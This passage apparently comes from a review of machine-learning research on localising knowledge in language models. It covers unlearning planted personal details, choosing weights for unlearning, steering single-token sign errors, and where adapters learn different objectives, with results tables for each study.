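The data includes 100 people to forget and 100 to retain for each of four kinds of detail: email address, phone number, birth city and driver's licence. Questions in the forget set are always about a different kind of detail from those in the retain set, because some methods did poorly when both sets covered the same kind.

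Boglioni and colleagues measure precision as the probability that a random weight assigned to the forget groups gets a higher score than a random weight outside them. The score reflects how much unlearning changed the weight, or how far it reversed the planted change. A precision of 0.5 means no targeting and 1 means perfect targeting. They tried several scores and reported the most favourable one for each method.

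The study tested three current unlearning methods and an oracle. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, edits a few early to middle layers. MemFlex uses gradients to choose modules where the forget and retain data differ. SimNPO trains the whole model to make the unwanted answers less likely. The oracle is given the weights that hold the forget set and changes only those, raising the loss on the forget set and lowering it on the retain set.

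The table shows the results for email addresses, with the 1B model's result first in each cell. The forget and retain columns give the share of tokens in the correct answers that the model still ranks first. The MMLU column gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Method | Forget set | Retain set | MMLU | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63%, 37% | 59%, 69% | +0.1, +0.2 | 0.500, 0.500 |
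| MemFlex | 37%, 2% | 98%, 100% | −1.5, −1.5 | 0.500, 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 18%, 10% | 100%, 100% | −1.8, −28.8 | 0.515, 0.512 |
| Oracle | 2%, 2% | 100%, 100% | −1.2, −1.5 | 0.915, 0.911 |

Precision was nearly the same for the other three kinds of detail. The oracle's precision is high by construction. Changing 83% of its permitted weights and no others would give a value of 0.915.

SimNPO suppressed most of the email addresses without targeting the planted weights, and so did MemFlex in the 7B model. Both had side effects in the 7B model. SimNPO lowered the MMLU score by 28.8 points. After MemFlex, the model still ranked the retained answers first but gave them a probability close to zero, compared with 99.9% for the oracle.

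To test whether the addresses were gone, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details, then prompted them 200 times for each person in the forget set. Many addresses came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO and fewest after the oracle. But poor targeting doesn't always make the knowledge easy to recover. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted this attack as well as the oracle did, despite a precision of about 0.52 or less, and in the 7B model MemFlex leaked no phone numbers.

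### How planted storage differs from natural storage

In ordinary training, text about a person can update every weight, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting memory may not be very localised. Planting also made memorisation harder. The models recalled fewer details than models trained without the restriction, and recall was unreliable when each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights.

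The random scatter also puts methods that edit whole components at a disadvantage. The forget set's weights make up 15% of the eligible weights and are spread throughout the network, so choosing the right layer or module can't raise precision much unless the method also changes the right individual weights inside it. Boglioni and colleagues checked the precision of AlphaEdit and MemFlex within the components each method had edited and found no improvement. Neither method is designed to find a random pattern of individual weights, so the test doesn't show how well they would find knowledge that training had concentrated in a few layers.

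To recall a phone number, the model also needs weights other than the planted ones to process the name and turn the stored information into an answer. A patching experiment could correctly identify those weights as causes of the output and still score 0.5 here, because precision measures only where training stored the data.

### Choosing weights by the planned update

Instead of asking where a model stores knowledge, one can ask which weights the planned unlearning should change. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, use gradients to predict what the first unlearning step would do if it could update only one group of weights, then score the group as

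(predicted forgetting − predicted damage) / (unspecific change + a small constant)

Selecting weights separately for SimNPO and for NPO, the method it is based on, produced two sets with an overlap score of 0.143. This means the sets shared only a quarter of their weights, although both methods aim to make the same answers less likely. Some of this difference may be due to noise in the search.

In Qian and colleagues' main comparison on fictitious authors, choosing weights at random did better than seven of nine other methods for both NPO and SimNPO. Their full method, which can also revise its selection during training, beat random choice by only 0.005 for NPO and 0.007 for SimNPO. On LACUNA's 7B model, it beat all three comparison methods for both NPO and SimNPO. With the oracle's training objective, however, several other methods did better on average over the four kinds of detail, and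 the ranking changed with the kind of detail and the random seed. Predicting the effect of the first step is therefore not yet a reliable way to choose weights.

Qian and colleagues also planted facts in Qwen2.5-7B through known sets of weights and could identify the right set almost perfectly (0.981 on the same scale as LACUNA's precision). Yet the place where a fact was stored was also the better place to unlearn it in only 17 of 36 cases. An added adapter was the better place in 35 of the 36, so if about half the facts had been planted in an adapter and half in the model's own weights, the two places would match in about half the cases anyway. The experiment shows that one place can be better for unlearning wherever the fact is stored, but the 36 cases are not 36 independent failures of localisation.

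### Sign errors that steering could not change

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) tested steering on errors that consist of one wrong token. In one example, Qwen-2.5-72B computed every product in a determinant correctly but wrote a minus where it needed a plus, and answered 323 instead of 83.

Five models produced 3,253 solutions to problems on 4×4 determinants and integration by parts, some with sign errors and some correct. Each solution was replayed up to the sign, and the logit lens converted the residual stream at each layer into token scores as if that layer were the last. These scores gave the lead of the written sign over the other sign at every layer. Depending on the model and task, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the network for 70–100% of the errors.

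For each model, they then picked two or three late MLP layers that contributed most to the lead, found a direction that represents a minus sign, and subtracted it at or near those layers. The next table shows how often the strongest subtraction changed the sign.

| Model | Wrong minus, integration | Wrong minus, determinants | Correct minus, determinants | Correct plus, determinants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
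| Gemma-3-27B | 54% | 39% | 59% | 10% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 76% | 34% | 63% | 79% |
| Phi-4-14B | 4% | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% | 35% | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 37% | 28% | 42% | 0% |

On the cases Agarwal and colleagues held out for the final test, the rate for wrong minus signs ranged from 4% to 93%, although the 93% comes from only 14 cases. Random directions of the same size changed 1 of 923 signs, so the effect is specific to the chosen direction. But a large subtraction may go beyond anything that happens in an unaltered run, as with the inflated effects of learned directions.

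Even successful steering didn't correct errors selectively. On determinants, it changed a larger share of correct minus signs than of wrong ones in every model except Phi-4. The direction represents minus signs in general, so removing it helps only when the minus sign is wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues predicted Phi-4's resistance to steering before scoring the final test cases. They attribute it to redundancy, since about 15 of its late layers contribute to the sign, and to the size of the lead, which had a median of 17.8 logits on determinants. They also distinguish layers that always push towards minus from layers that amplify whichever sign the model already favours, and suggest that amplifiers resist steering. The results fit this suggestion poorly. Llama had the clearest amplifier but was the easiest model to steer on integration, while Qwen had the clearest fixed push towards minus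 but was harder to steer than every model except Phi-4.

Phi-4 may not be an example of localisation that is correct but gives no control. When Agarwal and colleagues ablated the 15 layers that contributed most, the lead fell by only 1.34 logits from 17.8. Either other parts of the model compensated, or those layers weren't the main cause. The logit lens can't distinguish between these explanations because it shows when the sign becomes readable, not what produces it. Correct signs also mostly became readable late, as did the signs in simple subtraction problems in four of the five models.

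### The same objectives in different regions

In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) compared training sites directly, without a localisation step. They trained adapters on five objectives, placing them in the early, middle, late or all layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They measured acquisition (success on direct and paraphrased questions), transfer (success on new kinds of example) and boundedness (how often the model withheld the new behaviour where it didn't apply).

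The table compares one strong region for each objective with training in all layers.

| Objective | Region | Acquisition, region and all layers | Transfer, region and all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new word for a known concept | Early | 97%, 100% | 41%, 85% |
| A new fact | Late | 52%, 90% | 63%, 82% |
| A rule for when to act | Middle | 88%, 94% | 90%, 94% |
| A cause and its effect | Middle | 99%, 100% | 68%, 80% |
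| A procedure with ordered steps | Middle | 76%, 83% | 62%, 69% |

The best region depends on both the objective and the measure. In Ramnauth and Scassellati's experiments, early layers were best for learning a new word and for keeping its use within bounds (68%, compared with 40% for all layers), but later layers were better for transfer. For the rule about when to act, late layers were best for acquisition at 93%, while middle layers were about 22 points better at withholding the action when the rule didn't apply. The main patterns mostly remained when the regions and the full model had about the same number of trainable weights.

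Some of these preferences recur across models. In all five models tested, late layers did better than early ones on transfer for new facts. But the model explained more of the variation in the results (34.2%) than the objective did (25.0%). Ramnauth and Scassellati trained every model with budgets tuned on Llama, so some of the differences between models may come from undertraining. A developer still can't assume the best region in one model will be the best in another.

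The best place to insert a fact may also depend on the editing method. ROME worked almost equally well at most depths of GPT-J, whereas adapters in Llama's early layers reached only 32% acquisition for new facts. This comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and scores.

### A wrong location or a different question

If intervening on a located part works poorly, the researcher may have located the wrong part. Or the researcher may have correctly found what produced the output, or where training stored the data, but the intervention's success may depend on something else.

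For suppressing an answer, the evidence favours the second explanation. Lee and colleagues knew which vectors they had trained, but unlearning in those vectors brought no benefit. SimNPO suppressed most of LACUNA's personal data while barely targeting the weights that held it. Hase and colleagues interpret their results the same way, and don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong about where a model carries a fact.

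Mislocation is a more plausible problem when the goal is to remove knowledge so that it doesn't return. Guo and colleagues found that choosing different layers made relearning harder, and LACUNA's oracle leaked the fewest email addresses. But the oracle differs from the competing methods in both training objective and location. Boglioni and colleagues don't report a control that applies the same objective to a random set of weights of equal size. Lee and colleagues ran that kind of control but didn't test relearning.

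An experiment combining the two designs would help settle the question. It would apply the oracle's objective separately to the planted weights, to random weights and to weights chosen by a localisation method, then test how much of the data can be recovered from each of the three resulting models. If the least data were recovered after editing the planted weights, location would matter for lasting removal, and the result for the chosen weights would show how much of that benefit current methods achieve. If the same amount were recovered from all three models, even a perfect localisation method would give no advantage for this kind of unlearning.
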